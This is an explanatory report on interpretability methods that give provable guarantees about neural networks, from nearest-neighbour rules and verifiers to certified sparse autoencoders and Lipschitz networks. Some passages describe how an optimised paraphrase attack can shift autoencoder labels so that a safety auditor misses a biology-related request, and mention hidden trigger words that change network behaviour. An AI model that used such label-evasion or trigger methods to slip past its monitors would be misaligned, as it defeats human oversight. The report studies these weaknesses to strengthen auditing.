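# Structure-imposing interpretability: building networks whose behaviour is guaranteed by conditions on the world

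## What a guarantee needs: a structure, a condition and a property

Structure-imposing interpretability is an approach to building neural networks whose behaviour people can vouch for in advance. A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, which training sets so that the function's outputs fit a collection of examples. Designers usually let training set these numbers freely and study the result afterwards. Here, the designer first constrains the network, or the way it reaches its answers, choosing a constraint that makes it possible to prove a useful property mathematically. The property may be that the network classifies correctly, or that the explanation accompanying an answer is informative. The term covers a family of methods published under other names, including provable interpretability, interpretability by design, formal explanation and identifiability.

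Here, a guarantee is a proved statement that if a network has a certain structure, and a certain condition holds of the data or the world, then a certain property follows. The designer can choose the structure but not the condition, and most of the difficulty comes from the condition.

### Classifiers, data and ground truth

A classifier is a function that takes an input, such as a photograph or an email, and returns one class from a fixed list. *Statistical Learning Theory* (von Luxburg and Schölkopf, 2008) sets out the standard account with little mathematics. The account assumes a probability distribution over pairs of an input and a label, which fixes how often each pair turns up. The training examples and the inputs the classifier receives later are all drawn independently from this distribution. Nobody knows the distribution itself, only the examples drawn from it.

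The distribution comes from the data-generating process, meaning whatever in the world produces the inputs and their true labels. For handwritten digits, this process consists of the writers, their pens, the scanner, and each writer's intention to write a 3 or an 8. The ground truth of an input is its correct class, whatever the network outputs. A label in a dataset is somebody's record of the ground truth, and it can be wrong, since people who sort emails into spam and not spam make mistakes. Sometimes the input does not determine the class. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf give the example of guessing a person's sex from height: if 60% of people who are 1.70 metres tall are men, every classifier errs on at least 40% of people of that height, and no structure imposed on a network can remove those errors.

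The account's other assumptions can fail too. Chemists looking for new drugs choose by hand which compounds to test, so the labelled compounds are not a random sample of all compounds. The distribution may also change between testing and use, which is called distribution shift. Even when all the assumptions hold, we cannot directly calculate the classifier's error rate over the whole distribution, which is what everyone wants to know, because the distribution is unknown.

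### Finding structure and imposing it

One of the two broad ways to understand what a network does is to train it first and then take it apart. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes this reverse engineering as a sequence of steps: split the network into components, form a hypothesis about the role of each, and test the hypotheses. Researchers have recovered circuits this way, which are groups of components that together carry out a recognisable computation. In one case they found that a small network had learned to do modular addition (the arithmetic of a clock face) using Fourier transforms, a method nobody had programmed into it. The work is difficult, partly because single neurons, the obvious components to start from, tend to respond to several unrelated things at once.

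The alternative is to decide on the structure before training. Sharkey and colleagues treat this as a separate thread of research, running from decision trees and linear models to recent networks whose decisions pass through human-understandable concepts. A proof can take an imposed structure as a premise because the network has it by construction. A structure that researchers find in a trained network is an empirical hypothesis, and they must look for it again after the next training run. However, imposing a structure may rule out the function that would have worked best.

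Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) argue in *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries* that existing definitions of interpretability don't help people design or test models. One common definition calls a model interpretable if a user can correctly predict its outputs. Checking this input by input is hopeless even for tiny images, since there are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible black-and-white images of ten by ten pixels. They propose requiring the model to first compress its input into a few variables that carry everything relevant to the answer, so that the check can run over those variables instead. They present their full list of requirements as a hypothesis about what interpretability is, but the counting argument holds even if that hypothesis is wrong. Any claim about all inputs has to rest on reasoning about inputs that nobody has tried, and the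 model's structure provides a basis for that reasoning.

### An unchanged answer and a correct one

*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes two kinds of guarantee about classifiers. A classifier is *robust* at an input, with radius ε, if it gives the same output for every input within distance ε. It is *astute* there if that output is also the true label for all those inputs. Robustness is a property of the function the network computes, so it could in principle be proved from the network's parameters alone. Astuteness also depends on the true labels, which are facts about the world.

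The certificate in *Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models* (2026) mixes the two. It applies to a classifier that gives each text a score, positive for toxic and negative for safe. The method bounds the lowest and highest scores that can result from any perturbation, up to a chosen size, of the text's numerical encoding. A text counts as certified if this whole interval lies on the correct side of zero. The interval is derived mathematically from the network, but which side is correct depends on a label that somebody supplied. For a new text without a label, the method can still show that no perturbation up to that size flips the output, which is useful but doesn't establish that the original output was right.

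Robustness can even cause errors. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) reports tests on images of handwritten digits, altered so that people gave them a new label while the classifier's output stayed the same. State-of-the-art robust classifiers disagreed with the human labellers on many of these images, and more robust classifiers disagreed more often. If the correct label changes somewhere inside a region, a proof that the network's output is constant over that region also proves that the network is wrong somewhere in it.

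So a claim that a network is correct always depends on something besides the network. Suppose a network has passed every test so far. For any untested input, some labelling of all inputs agrees with every test result but gives that input a different class from the one the network outputs. If that labelling is the true one, the network is wrong. Examining the network more closely cannot rule it out, because which labelling is true is a fact about the world. Any proof that the network is right on the untested input must therefore include a premise that excludes this labelling. This report calls such a premise a condition.

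*The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) gives an example with bowls of oatmeal. Each bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and reeking or not, so there are eight kinds. After someone tastes six kinds and records which are tasty, there are still four possible ways to label the other two. Any classifier's predictions for those two are both right under one labelling, both wrong under another, and half right under the remaining two. Averaged over the four labellings, its error on the untasted bowls is one half, the same as guessing by coin flip. The no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and others proved in the 1990s, generalise this result to every learning algorithm.

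A well-known objection to reading too much into that average is that it gives all labellings equal weight. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) points out that equal weights already imply that the training data provide no evidence about anything else, and Sterkenburg and Grünwald agree that this amounts to assuming that learning is impossible. The objection works against the slogan that all learning algorithms are equally good, but it does not affect the argument above, which needs only one awkward labelling and assigns no probabilities. The usual alternative, a preference for simple labellings, is also an assumption about the world. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) expresses the dependence on such assumptions as a formula, in which an algorithm's performance depends on how well it matches the labellings that may turn out to be true.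 Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that many standard algorithms take as input both the data and an explicit model that expresses a bias, and that learning theory can then prove that they do well *relative to that model*.

### The nearest-neighbour rule, worked in full

The nearest-neighbour rule, the oldest classification rule, is a good first case. It stores the training examples with their labels and gives each new input the label of the stored example nearest to it. *Explaining the Success of Nearest Neighbor Methods in Prediction* (Chen and Shah, 2018) traces the rule to the *Book of Optics*, which Alhazen wrote in the early eleventh century. The rule is interpretable because anyone who doubts an answer can look at the example behind it.

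Choose a distance r and suppose that the stored labels are right. Suppose also that two things hold of the world:

1. Separation: any two inputs of different classes lie more than r apart.
2. Coverage: every input that can occur lies within r of some training example.

Then the rule is always correct. Coverage ensures that some training example lies within r of the new input, so the nearest one does too. Separation ensures that an example this close has the same class as the input, so its label is correct.

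A numerical example shows that the proof needs both conditions. Suppose a sensor gives readings between 0 and 1, intact parts read at most 0.4, cracked parts read at least 0.6, and r is 0.15. With training examples at 0.1, 0.3, 0.65 and 0.9, every possible reading has an example within r, and the rule never errs. Without the example at 0.3, the classes are still as far apart, but an intact part that reads 0.4 is 0.3 from the nearest intact example and only 0.25 from a cracked one, so the rule calls it cracked. *Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples* (2017) gives the same two requirements, that opposite labels are far apart and that test points are close to training data.

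There is encouraging evidence that separation holds in curated image collections. Yang and colleagues measured the distance between two images as the largest difference in any single pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1. In CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, the closest two training images with different labels were 0.212 apart. In a set of house numbers the distance was 0.094, after they removed three bad examples out of 73,257. *OCCAM* (2024) reports similar gaps for a collection with 200 classes, under several measures of distance. Separation is less common in tables of data. Of the thirteen datasets in *Connecting Interpretability and Robustness in Decision Trees through Separation* (2021), five contained nearly identical entries with different labels, and in the worst of them about a third of the entries had to be removed before the rest were separated at all.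 All of these are measurements on samples, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge for their own, and the smallest gap in a sample can shrink but not grow as more examples are added.

The example fails because covering the input space takes too many training examples. Suppose each input consists of measurements between 0 and 1. A grid with spacing 0.1 needs ten training examples for one measurement, a hundred for two, and ten billion (10¹⁰) for ten. No other arrangement achieves the same closeness with fewer examples, because each example covers a cube with sides of 0.1, and it takes 10¹⁰ such cubes to fill the space. Ten measurements is very few, since even a small greyscale image of a digit has 784 pixels.

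Coverage need only hold for inputs that occur, and these do not fill the whole cube, since almost every random arrangement of pixels is noise that no camera will produce. How much this helps has to be measured, and for raw pixels it is not enough. Park, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Feature Alignment*, ran the nearest-neighbour rule on the same kind of pixel distance and found it wrong on about 82% of CIFAR-10's test images and 21% of handwritten digits. (Their table labels these figures "accuracy", but their discussion only makes sense if they are error rates.) The CIFAR-10 classes are well separated, with every test image at least 0.22 from every training image of another class. But the training examples were too sparse for the rule to work, since each misclassified image must have had no training image of its own class closer than 0.22.

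Park and colleagues rightly conclude that separation alone is not enough. They also infer from this that accuracy and robustness conflict in pixel space itself, which does not follow, because Yang and colleagues had proved that an accurate and robust classifier always exists when the classes are separated. That classifier compares an input with every possible member of each class, while the nearest-neighbour rule compares it only with the training examples. The rule's failure shows that we can know a good classifier exists and still be far from having one.

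There are two ways to get a more usable guarantee from the example. The first is to find a condition that people can check. General theorems about nearest neighbours assume, for instance, that inputs rarely fall near the boundary between classes, which Chen and Shah concede is difficult to verify on a real dataset. They instead consider clustered data, as in product recommendation or the outlining of organs in medical scans, because practitioners can often estimate the clusters from the data and interpret them.

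The other way is to change the structure so that the rule returns no answer whenever the nearest training example is more than r away. Every answer it gives is then correct under separation alone, by the second half of the proof, and coverage determines only how often it answers. Anyone who has the training set can measure the distance for each input as it arrives. Chen and Shah note that Alhazen's description already included such an option to reject.

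Much the same questions apply to far more elaborate methods:

1. What does the designer impose?
2. What must then be true of the world?
3. Who can check it, and when?

The designer builds the rule with rejection to copy the label of a training example within distance r of the input, and to give no answer if there is none. The guarantee requires inputs from different classes to be more than r apart and the training labels to be correct. The owner of the training set can refute the separation condition by finding two examples within r of each other that have different labels, but cannot confirm it for unseen inputs.

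## What it costs to prove things about an unconstrained network

The nearest-neighbour rule with rejection is easy to prove things about because its designer chose its form with a proof in mind. With most networks, anyone who wants a guarantee has to derive it from the trained parameters. Those parameters fully determine the network's function, so questions about the function alone, rather than whether its answers are true, need no condition on the world. But answering them can take too long to be practical.

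### Sufficient reasons

People who use a network may want to know which parts of the input its answer depends on. A *sufficient reason* is a set of input values that, when held fixed, keep the output the same whatever the remaining values are. Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues (2019) illustrate this in *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions* with a function of three variables, each 0 or 1. It returns 1 if the first two are both 1 or if the third is 0. On the input (1, 1, 1), the first two values are a sufficient reason, since changing the third makes no difference. On (0, 0, 0), the function also returns 1, but the third value is sufficient by itself. A sufficient reason therefore applies to one particular input and doesn't show which variables matter to the function in general.

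The whole input is always a sufficient reason, so only small sufficient reasons are informative. Under the strict definition they are often large, because a set fails if even one unusual way of filling in the remaining values changes the output. Wäldchen and colleagues therefore study a probabilistic version. A set is *δ-relevant* if the output stays the same with probability at least δ when we hold the values in the set fixed and choose each of the others by a fair coin flip.

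For the input (1, 1, 1) in the example, holding nothing fixed preserves the output with probability 5/8, holding the first value gives 3/4, and holding the first two gives 1. Holding the first and third gives only 1/2, which is lower than holding the first alone. Adding a value can therefore make a set worse, which cannot happen with strict sufficient reasons. As a result, a search that builds up a set one value at a time can go wrong.

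Both definitions concern the network's output, not the ground truth. If a network classifies a cow as a horse, a sufficient reason is a set of pixels that guarantees the wrong answer.

### How hard it is to find a small one

Wäldchen and colleagues proved that, for δ from 1/2 up to but not including 1, it is NP^PP-complete to decide whether an input has a δ-relevant set of at most k values. NP^PP combines the difficulties of NP and PP. NP contains the problems for which we can check a proposed solution quickly, but finding one may require searching through exponentially many candidates. PP contains problems that amount to counting, such as whether more than half of all possible inputs make a formula true. A complete problem is as hard as any in its class. An input with d values has 2^d candidate sets, and judging one of them exactly means counting over exponentially many ways to fill in the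 remaining values.

In practice, the counting is the smaller problem. We can draw a few thousand random fillings and see how often the output stays the same, which misleads us only when the true probability is very close to δ. Wäldchen and colleagues formalise this with a variant in which we only have to distinguish sets with probability at least δ from sets with probability at most δ − γ, for some chosen gap γ. Randomised algorithms can then do the counting quickly with a small chance of error.

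The search remains hard even with the gap. Unless P = NP, which few computer scientists believe, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a set within a factor d^(1−α) of the smallest, for any α above zero. Returning the entire input already comes within a factor d, so no fast method can guarantee a much better explanation in general than the whole image.

These are worst-case results about all Boolean functions, including ones built to be difficult, and a particular trained network may be much easier. They still mean that every fast tool must risk returning a set that is far too large, give up its guarantee, or sometimes fail to finish. Merlin-Arthur classifiers, covered later in this report, avoid this limit by training another network to propose the features.

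Coin flips are also unsatisfactory because they mostly fill an image with noise, so whether a set is δ-relevant can depend on inputs that never occur. Amir, Bassan and Katz (2024), in *Hard to Explain*, restrict sufficient reasons to realistic inputs. They pair the classifier with a detector, a second model that accepts some inputs as realistic and rejects the others, and require the output to stay the same only for fillings that the detector accepts. Suppose a decision tree sorts images into the digits 0 and 1. A few pixels may be enough to determine the output if every image shows a zero or a one, but not if the remaining pixels can depict a cat.

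This restriction is sensible but computationally demanding. Amir and colleagues proved, under mild assumptions, that explaining a classifier relative to a detector is at least as hard as explaining the detector. The table gives their results for two simple classifiers: a linear one, which compares a weighted sum of its inputs with a threshold, and a decision diagram, which slightly generalises a decision tree.

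| Task | Linear, all inputs | Linear, inputs a neural network accepts | Diagram, all inputs | Diagram, inputs a neural network accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the fewest values whose change can alter the output | polynomial | NP-complete | polynomial | NP-complete |
| Find the smallest sufficient reason | polynomial | Σ₂ᴾ-complete | NP-complete | Σ₂ᴾ-complete |
| Count the fillings that alter the output | #P-complete | #P-complete | polynomial | #P-complete |

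"Polynomial" usually means that an ordinary computer will finish at realistic sizes. An NP-complete task has no known method that is fast on every instance, but general-purpose solvers can often handle the instances people care about, and a solution is quick to check. With a Σ₂ᴾ-complete task, even checking is hard. Confirming that a proposed set of inputs is a sufficient reason means ruling out every way of filling in the other inputs that would change the output, so the search for such a set contains another hard problem. For a #P-complete task, an exact count is generally infeasible, and people settle for sampling.

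Finding a neural network's smallest sufficient reason is Σ₂ᴾ-complete with or without a neural detector. For simple models, however, adding a detector removes a large part of their appeal, which is that their explanations are easy to compute. Even a linear detector makes the first task in the table NP-complete for a linear classifier.

The detector also makes the guarantee again depend on a condition on the world, because a restricted sufficient reason covers only the inputs the detector accepts. If the detector wrongly rejects inputs that do occur, the explanation may fail on them. Amir and colleagues concede that assuming a good detector is "highly non-trivial" and cite work suggesting that modelling realistic inputs is often harder than classifying them.

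### What a verifier can certify

A neural network verifier takes a network and a region of inputs and tries to prove that the network gives one class throughout the region. The networks it handles are mostly built from ReLUs, units that pass on a positive input unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. If we knew which of the two each unit was doing, the network would be a linear function and easy to bound. With n units that could do either, there are up to 2ⁿ cases, which is about a million for 20 units and a number with about 69,000 digits for 230,000. Verifiers avoid checking most cases separately by bounding many of them together with a looser linear approximation. They split a unit into its two cases only where the bound is too loose for a proof.

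*Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2026) uses a verifier to find something close to a sufficient reason. In its simplest form, the search takes the pixels one at a time. The verifier checks whether the class stays the same when the current pixel and all the pixels already released may each change by up to ε. If the verifier proves that it does, the search releases the current pixel too. If the verifier finds a counterexample, the pixel stays fixed and becomes part of the explanation. A 28-by-28-pixel image of a digit can need 784 queries, each taking exponential time in the worst case, so the method sets a time limit on every query.

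When a pixel's query timed out, earlier methods added the pixel to the explanation and held it fixed in later queries. De Palma and colleagues instead mark it "unknown" and let it vary in later queries. This enlarges the search region, which makes counterexamples easier to find, and a query ends as soon as one is found. They also reuse the case splits from one query in the next, and look for new counterexamples near the most promising point from the previous search. The table gives their average times per image, on a single GPU with a limit of 60 seconds per query. Pixel values run from 0 to 1.

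| Network | Images | ε | Earlier definition | With "unknown" pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 layers, about 25,000 ReLUs | handwritten digits | 0.25 | 45 minutes | 10 minutes |
| 3 layers, about 25,000 ReLUs | CIFAR-10 photographs | 8/255 | 2½ hours | 19 minutes |
| 7 layers, about 230,000 ReLUs | handwritten digits | 0.25 | 4 hours | 1¼ hours |
| 7 layers, about 230,000 ReLUs | CIFAR-10 photographs | 16/255 | 7 hours | 1¾ hours |

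The times for the larger network are averages over only three images. On digits, its explanations contained 457 of the 784 pixels on average. The verifier found counterexamples for 207 of these and ran out of time on the other 249 or so. An explanation that includes more than half of the image explains little, although De Palma and colleagues show a digit for which the pixels with counterexamples alone trace a recognisable change into another digit. On a network with only 20 ReLUs and a smaller ε of 0.1, the explanations averaged 71 pixels.

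The certificate covers less than a sufficient reason would, because each pixel outside the explanation may change by at most ε. A black pixel can turn dark grey but never white. Both of the larger networks also came from *certified training*, which adjusts a network so that verifiers can prove it robust. The ordinarily trained networks in the same experiments had 20 and 100 ReLUs. Certified training had therefore already imposed a structure on the larger networks in the table, or at least pushed them strongly towards one.

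### Circuits with a certificate

Verifiers can also test the circuits that mechanistic interpretability recovers from trained networks. Researchers usually check a circuit by switching off the rest of the network, or setting it to some average value, and comparing outputs on a sample of inputs. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, replace the sample with a proof. They join a copy of the circuit to the full network, feed both the same input, and use a verifier to prove that the two outputs differ by at most a tolerance δ over whole regions around chosen inputs. A second version fixes the input, and the proof covers every value that the switched-off components could take as the full network processes a region of inputs. In their experiments on standard image networks from the verification literature, even minute perturbations made circuits found by sampling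 disagree with the full network.

A small circuit is easier to understand than a large one, but "smallest" has several meanings. Suppose a network combines the outputs of three components by exclusive-or, so that equal signals cancel. One component passes on x₂ and the other two each pass on x₁, so the network outputs x₂. Removing any one component changes the output, so a method that tries deleting one component at a time keeps all three. Removing both copies of x₁ together leaves the output unchanged, so one component is enough.

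Stronger kinds of minimality take more verifier calls. For a network with n components, Hadad and colleagues need on the order of log n calls to find a circuit in which at least one component is indispensable, and up to n² calls to find one in which every component is. If each call takes a minute, a network with a thousand components would need about ten minutes for the first and up to nearly two years for the second. Even the stronger guarantee would miss the cancelling pair.

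### Certificates for replacement networks

A language model's neurons are so hard to interpret that researchers often train a stand-in and study that instead. A *sparse autoencoder* reconstructs the model's internal state at some layer using a large set of units, only a few of which are active at a time, and a *transcoder* does the same for the output of one computational block. An automated procedure then labels each unit by the texts that activate it. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (September 2026), Ladner and Althoff call such stand-ins interpretable replacement networks and ask how much to trust the labels.

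They first tested paraphrases on small open models from five families. They compared the 20 most active units in each model's autoencoder before and after replacing one word with a synonym, replacing all the content words, or having a language model rephrase the sentence. GPT-2's autoencoder did worst. Averaged over layers, its overlap scores correspond to about 11 of the 20 units remaining among the most active after a single synonym and about 5 after a full rephrasing. For the autoencoder of Gemma 2 2B, a newer model from Google, the figures are about 18 and 14.

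One example is a request about how someone could culture a sample with laboratory equipment. Four of the eight most active units had labels related to biology, and none of those four remained among the most active after the attack. A safety auditor who relied on the labels might therefore let the request through. However, the attack used an optimiser to search the region spanned by the internal states of sentences that differ by swaps such as "somebody" for "someone", and the point it found need not be the internal state of any actual sentence. The example shows that the labels are unstable within that region, which is a weaker result than showing that a synonym can fool an auditor.

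Stability alone would prove little, because a stand-in that showed the same harmless units for every input would be perfectly stable and useless. Ladner and Althoff therefore certify faithfulness. They prove that, over a region of internal states, every coordinate of the stand-in's output stays within δ of the value it is supposed to reproduce. One such check for one layer of GPT-2, a 124-million-parameter model from 2019, took about 1.4 minutes on a laptop GPU.

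The results for the stand-ins were poor. At layer 1 the verifier certified the autoencoder to within a δ of just under 1, which is about as much as paraphrasing can shift the model's own state. The permitted error is therefore about as large as the changes one would like to interpret. The results were worse at later layers. Loose proofs cannot fully explain this, because the discrepancies Ladner and Althoff actually found by attacking the stand-ins also grew.

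Retraining the layer-6 autoencoder to take the certificate into account cut the certified error by about 90% and left fewer units active. Even so, the proof could guarantee for only two or three of the top twenty units that they would stay in the top twenty. Ladner and Althoff attribute this to GPT-2 itself, which changes its predicted next word for 21% of the single-synonym paraphrases. That is plausible, since an autoencoder that faithfully represents an unstable model should also be unstable.

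Each certificate also covers only a single layer. To chain them into a statement about the whole model, the outputs of each block must fall inside the region certified for the next, and at layer 6 of GPT-2 that region is about five times too small. Ladner and Althoff also acknowledge that a faithful stand-in may lack a unit for the dangerous thing an auditor is looking for.

### Using an explanation to shorten a proof

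None of these verifiers needs a theory of how the network works. Such a theory ought to help, since it could let a proof skip most of the cases. Gross and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tried this on a task called Max-of-K, in which the network receives K numbers and must output the largest. Their networks were transformers, the type used in today's language models, reduced to a single attention layer. An attention layer computes how much weight to give each item in a sequence and combines the items using those weights. They aimed to prove a lower bound on accuracy, the share of all sequences for which the network is right.

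Running the network on every sequence proves such a bound and gives the exact accuracy, but the length of the proof grows exponentially with K, the sequence length. If each number is an integer from 0 to 63, there are about 17 million sequences of four numbers and over 10¹⁸ sequences of ten.

Suppose we have worked out that attention gives most of its weight to the largest number, and that another part of the layer, the *OV circuit*, turns whatever receives the weight into the output. Then we can check how much more weight attention gives to the larger number in each pair, and how reliably the OV circuit reproduces each number. With 64 possible numbers, each check covers only 64 × 64 = 4,096 combinations, however long the sequences are.

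The shorter proof gives a looser bound because it assumes that the worst case of every check occurs at once, which may never happen for any real sequence. Wherever the network is right but the proof can't show it, the proof has to count an error. A proof that ignores the mechanism altogether can be even shorter, but its bound can be too loose to be useful. This tradeoff between the length of a proof and the tightness of its bound makes the method useful for testing explanations. In the general recipe that *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes, a researcher turns an explanation into a program that takes the network's weights and returns a worst-case bound on performance. A faithful explanation yields a tighter bound from less computation, so a researcher can detect a mistaken theory from a poor bound.

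Gross and colleagues claim only preliminary evidence that understanding makes proofs more compact. They couldn't shorten the part of the proof about the OV circuit by much, and they learned nothing qualitatively new about the networks from the proofs. Larger transformers also contain kinds of layer that these proofs don't cover.

The experiment is possible because a formula defines the correct answer. The largest of 3, 17, 5 and 9 is 17, regardless of any fact about the world. The researchers also decide which sequences count and how often. The accuracy bound is therefore a bound on correctness that requires no conditions on the world. Nobody has a formula for whether an email is spam or a photograph shows a cat. For those tasks, the same method could bound how often a network agrees with another program or with a list of recorded labels, but a further condition would have to connect that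 program or those labels with the truth.

### Settling for less than a proof

The obstacle that Gross and colleagues stress most is compounding structureless errors. An explanation accounts for the orderly part of a network's weights and leaves a remainder that looks like noise. A proof must hold even if all of this noise pushes in the worst direction at every step of the computation. A hundred error terms of size 0.01 add up to 1 in the worst case, but typically to about 0.1 if their signs are as good as random. With a million terms, the worst case is a thousand times the typical one, and sizeable networks have many millions of weights.

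The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that works on the theory of AI safety, proposes giving up worst-case guarantees. *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) suggests treating quantities as unrelated until somebody points out a relation between them, and then revising the estimate. Suppose we know only that two units in a network are each active on 10% of inputs. We can prove only that both are active together on between 0% and 10% of inputs, while the presumption of independence gives an estimate of 1%. If somebody then notices that both units respond to the same word, the estimate goes up. A list of such observations is a *heuristic argument*. It can take much less computation than a proof but, unlike a valid proof, it can be overturned by a later observation. Gross and colleagues suggest moving in this direction as a possible remedy for their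 own difficulty.

The presumption of independence may fail on the inputs where it matters most. Two units may be unrelated on ordinary inputs but fire together on strange ones, which an adversary will look for. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (Greenspan, Berman and colleagues, 2026) lists independence assumptions that fail under distribution shift among the field's standing concerns. So a heuristic estimate of a network's behaviour in use depends on a condition on the inputs that is hard to state in advance.

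Greenspan and colleagues would rather find a level of description at which the noise provably does not matter. They base their approach on renormalisation, a family of methods in physics for moving from a detailed description of a system to a coarser one. We can predict how a gas will push on a piston from its temperature and pressure without tracking individual molecules. Renormalisation averages out the fine detail step by step and tracks how the remaining quantities change, which separates the details that affect large-scale behaviour from those that fade.

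The proposal is to treat networks in the same way. Autoencoders of different sizes hint at what a change of scale might look like, since a unit for "scientist" in a small one may split into units for Einstein and Turing in a larger one. Greenspan and colleagues want a guarantee that, given a coarse description of a network, disturbances confined to the neglected detail can change some behaviour of interest by at most a stated amount. With such a bound, nobody would need to check the detail for hidden dangers.

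This is a research agenda, and it has not yet produced a guarantee of this kind for a realistic network. Greenspan and colleagues plan to start with a toy model that has a known hierarchy of features, then build a general tool for real models. They acknowledge that nobody knows the natural scale along which to coarsen a network, if there is one, and that the method may need too much computation to work on the largest models. Physics also has *dangerously irrelevant* quantities, which shrink as the description gets coarser but still decisively affect the result. A network could have one too, such as a secret trigger word that rarely occurs but drastically changes the network's behaviour when it does.

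The proposed guarantee also depends on disturbances being confined to the neglected detail. Somebody would have to show that the disturbances that occur in use stay within it, and an attacker has no reason to keep them there. For disturbances of the input, at least, a designer can get a bound by building the network so that its Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which it can stretch the distance between two inputs, stays below a chosen limit. This doesn't require discovering any natural scale.

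## Networks constrained to change slowly, in one direction or symmetrically

Every network made of standard layers other than attention layers has a Lipschitz constant, written L below. After ordinary training, L is usually large and nobody knows its exact value, so a designer who wants to use it in a proof limits it in advance.

### Limiting the constant

A network's constant is at most the product of its layers' constants. If one layer can at most double the distance between two inputs and the next can at most triple it, together they can increase it at most sixfold. So if every layer has a constant of at most 1, the network does too. ReLUs and most other nonlinear units already meet this limit, so designers mainly need to constrain the linear layers, which multiply their input by a matrix of weights. A matrix's largest singular value is the largest factor by which it can stretch any vector.

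*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) sorts the methods by where they impose the constraint. Some add a penalty during training that pushes each weight matrix towards being orthogonal, meaning that it rotates or reflects vectors without changing their length. Because training must also fit the data, the matrices end up only nearly orthogonal and the limit is not strict. Most methods instead train unconstrained numbers and compute each weight matrix from them with a formula that keeps its largest singular value at most 1. The simplest formula divides a matrix by its largest singular value. More recent methods change the training algorithm so that every step leads from one orthogonal matrix to another.

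Attention doesn't fit this scheme, because it multiplies parts of the input by each other and its slope grows without limit as the input grows. Designers can replace it with an operation that has a Lipschitz constant, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified against input changes comparable in size to those for convolutional networks, the older standard design for images.

### From a margin to a certified radius

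A classifier of this kind computes a score for each class and returns the class with the highest score. The margin is the difference between the highest and second-highest scores. Distances here are Euclidean, meaning the square root of the sum of the squared changes in each number.

Suppose the input moves by a distance d, so that the list of scores moves by at most Ld. The most efficient way to shrink the margin is to lower the top score and raise the runner-up by the same amount a. This moves the scores by √(a² + a²) = √2·a and reduces the margin by 2a, which is √2 times the distance moved. The margin therefore falls by at most √2·L·d, and the class cannot change while d is smaller than

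certified radius = margin / (√2·L).

With L = 1 and a margin of 0.5, no change to the input smaller than about 0.35 alters the class. Computing this bound takes one run of the network, whereas the verifiers described earlier needed minutes or hours per image.

A large margin is weak evidence of robustness unless the network's Lipschitz constant L is known. In an example from Brau and colleagues, an ordinary network classified a CIFAR-10 photograph with a margin of 10.2, but that margin vanished within a distance of about 0.07. A Lipschitz network had a certified radius of about 0.24 on the same photograph. Constraining L doesn't by itself produce large radii, so designers also change the training objective to reward margins above √2·L times the radius they want.

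Even so, the radii are small. A common benchmark radius is 36/255, or about 0.14, for pixel values between 0 and 1. A change of this size could shift a single colour value by 36 of its 255 brightness steps, or all 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image by about two thirds of a step each.

The software that computes a certificate can also be wrong. Some programs approximate the largest singular value from below, so stopping early makes L too small and the radius too large. Brau and colleagues describe a formal check of one published certifier, and Tobler and colleagues found exploitable flaws in that certifier. In one demonstration, it certified 98.42% of test images of digits at a radius of 1.58, although adversarial examples existed within that radius.

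A correctly computed certificate proves that the answer is stable, but not that it is correct, because the derivation doesn't use the true label. Researchers therefore report *certified accuracy*, the share of labelled test images that the network both classifies correctly and certifies at a chosen radius. This figure depends on the labels people assigned to the images, and it applies to new images only if they come from the same distribution.

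### When an accurate and stable classifier exists

Yang and colleagues proved that if inputs of different classes always lie at least 2r apart, a classifier exists that is correct on every input and on every point within r of it. The classifier is built from a function with a *local* Lipschitz constant of 1/r, which limits the function's slope only near the data.

The proof constructs the function by scoring each class as the distance from the input to the nearest possible member of that class, divided by r, and choosing the class with the lowest score. Moving an input changes its distance to any set by no more than the length of the move, which gives the constant 1/r. An input that belongs to a class scores 0 for that class and at least 2 for every other. After a move of less than r, the true class scores less than 1 and the others more than 1, so the answer stays correct.

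Yang and colleagues compared the gaps they measured with the perturbations researchers usually use to attack classifiers. Both are measured as the largest change in any single pixel value.

| Images | Smallest gap between classes | Largest r the gap allows | Usual attack size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.737 | 0.368 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 0.212 | 0.106 | 0.031 |
| House numbers | 0.094 | 0.047 | 0.031 |
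| Part of ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.090 | 0.005 |

The figures leave out a few duplicated or very noisy images. In each collection the gap allows an r larger than the usual attack, so a classifier could be both accurate and robust on these samples. The figures don't translate directinto the Euclidean radii above, because Euclidean distance is at least as large as the largest single change, and usually much larger for two unrelated photographs, which differ in thousands of values.

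The theorem allows no exceptions, so one pair of nearly identical images with different labels breaks its condition. Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, work with probabilities instead. They first show that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class puts nearly all of its probability on a region of tiny volume. This is because inputs that a classifier gets right despite perturbations of size ε must lie at least ε inside the region it assigns to their class, and in high dimensions almost all of a region's volume lies near its surface. For example, removing an outer layer 0.01 thick from a ball of radius 1 in 1,000 dimensions leaves only 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004%, of its volume.

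To guarantee that a robust classifier exists, Pal and colleagues require the classes to be separated as well as concentrated, because two classes could concentrate on the same small region. Each class must have a region that contains all but a share δ of its inputs, and at most a share γ of its inputs may fall within 2ε of the other classes' regions. There is then a classifier whose error is at most δ + γ, even when an adversary moves each input by up to ε.

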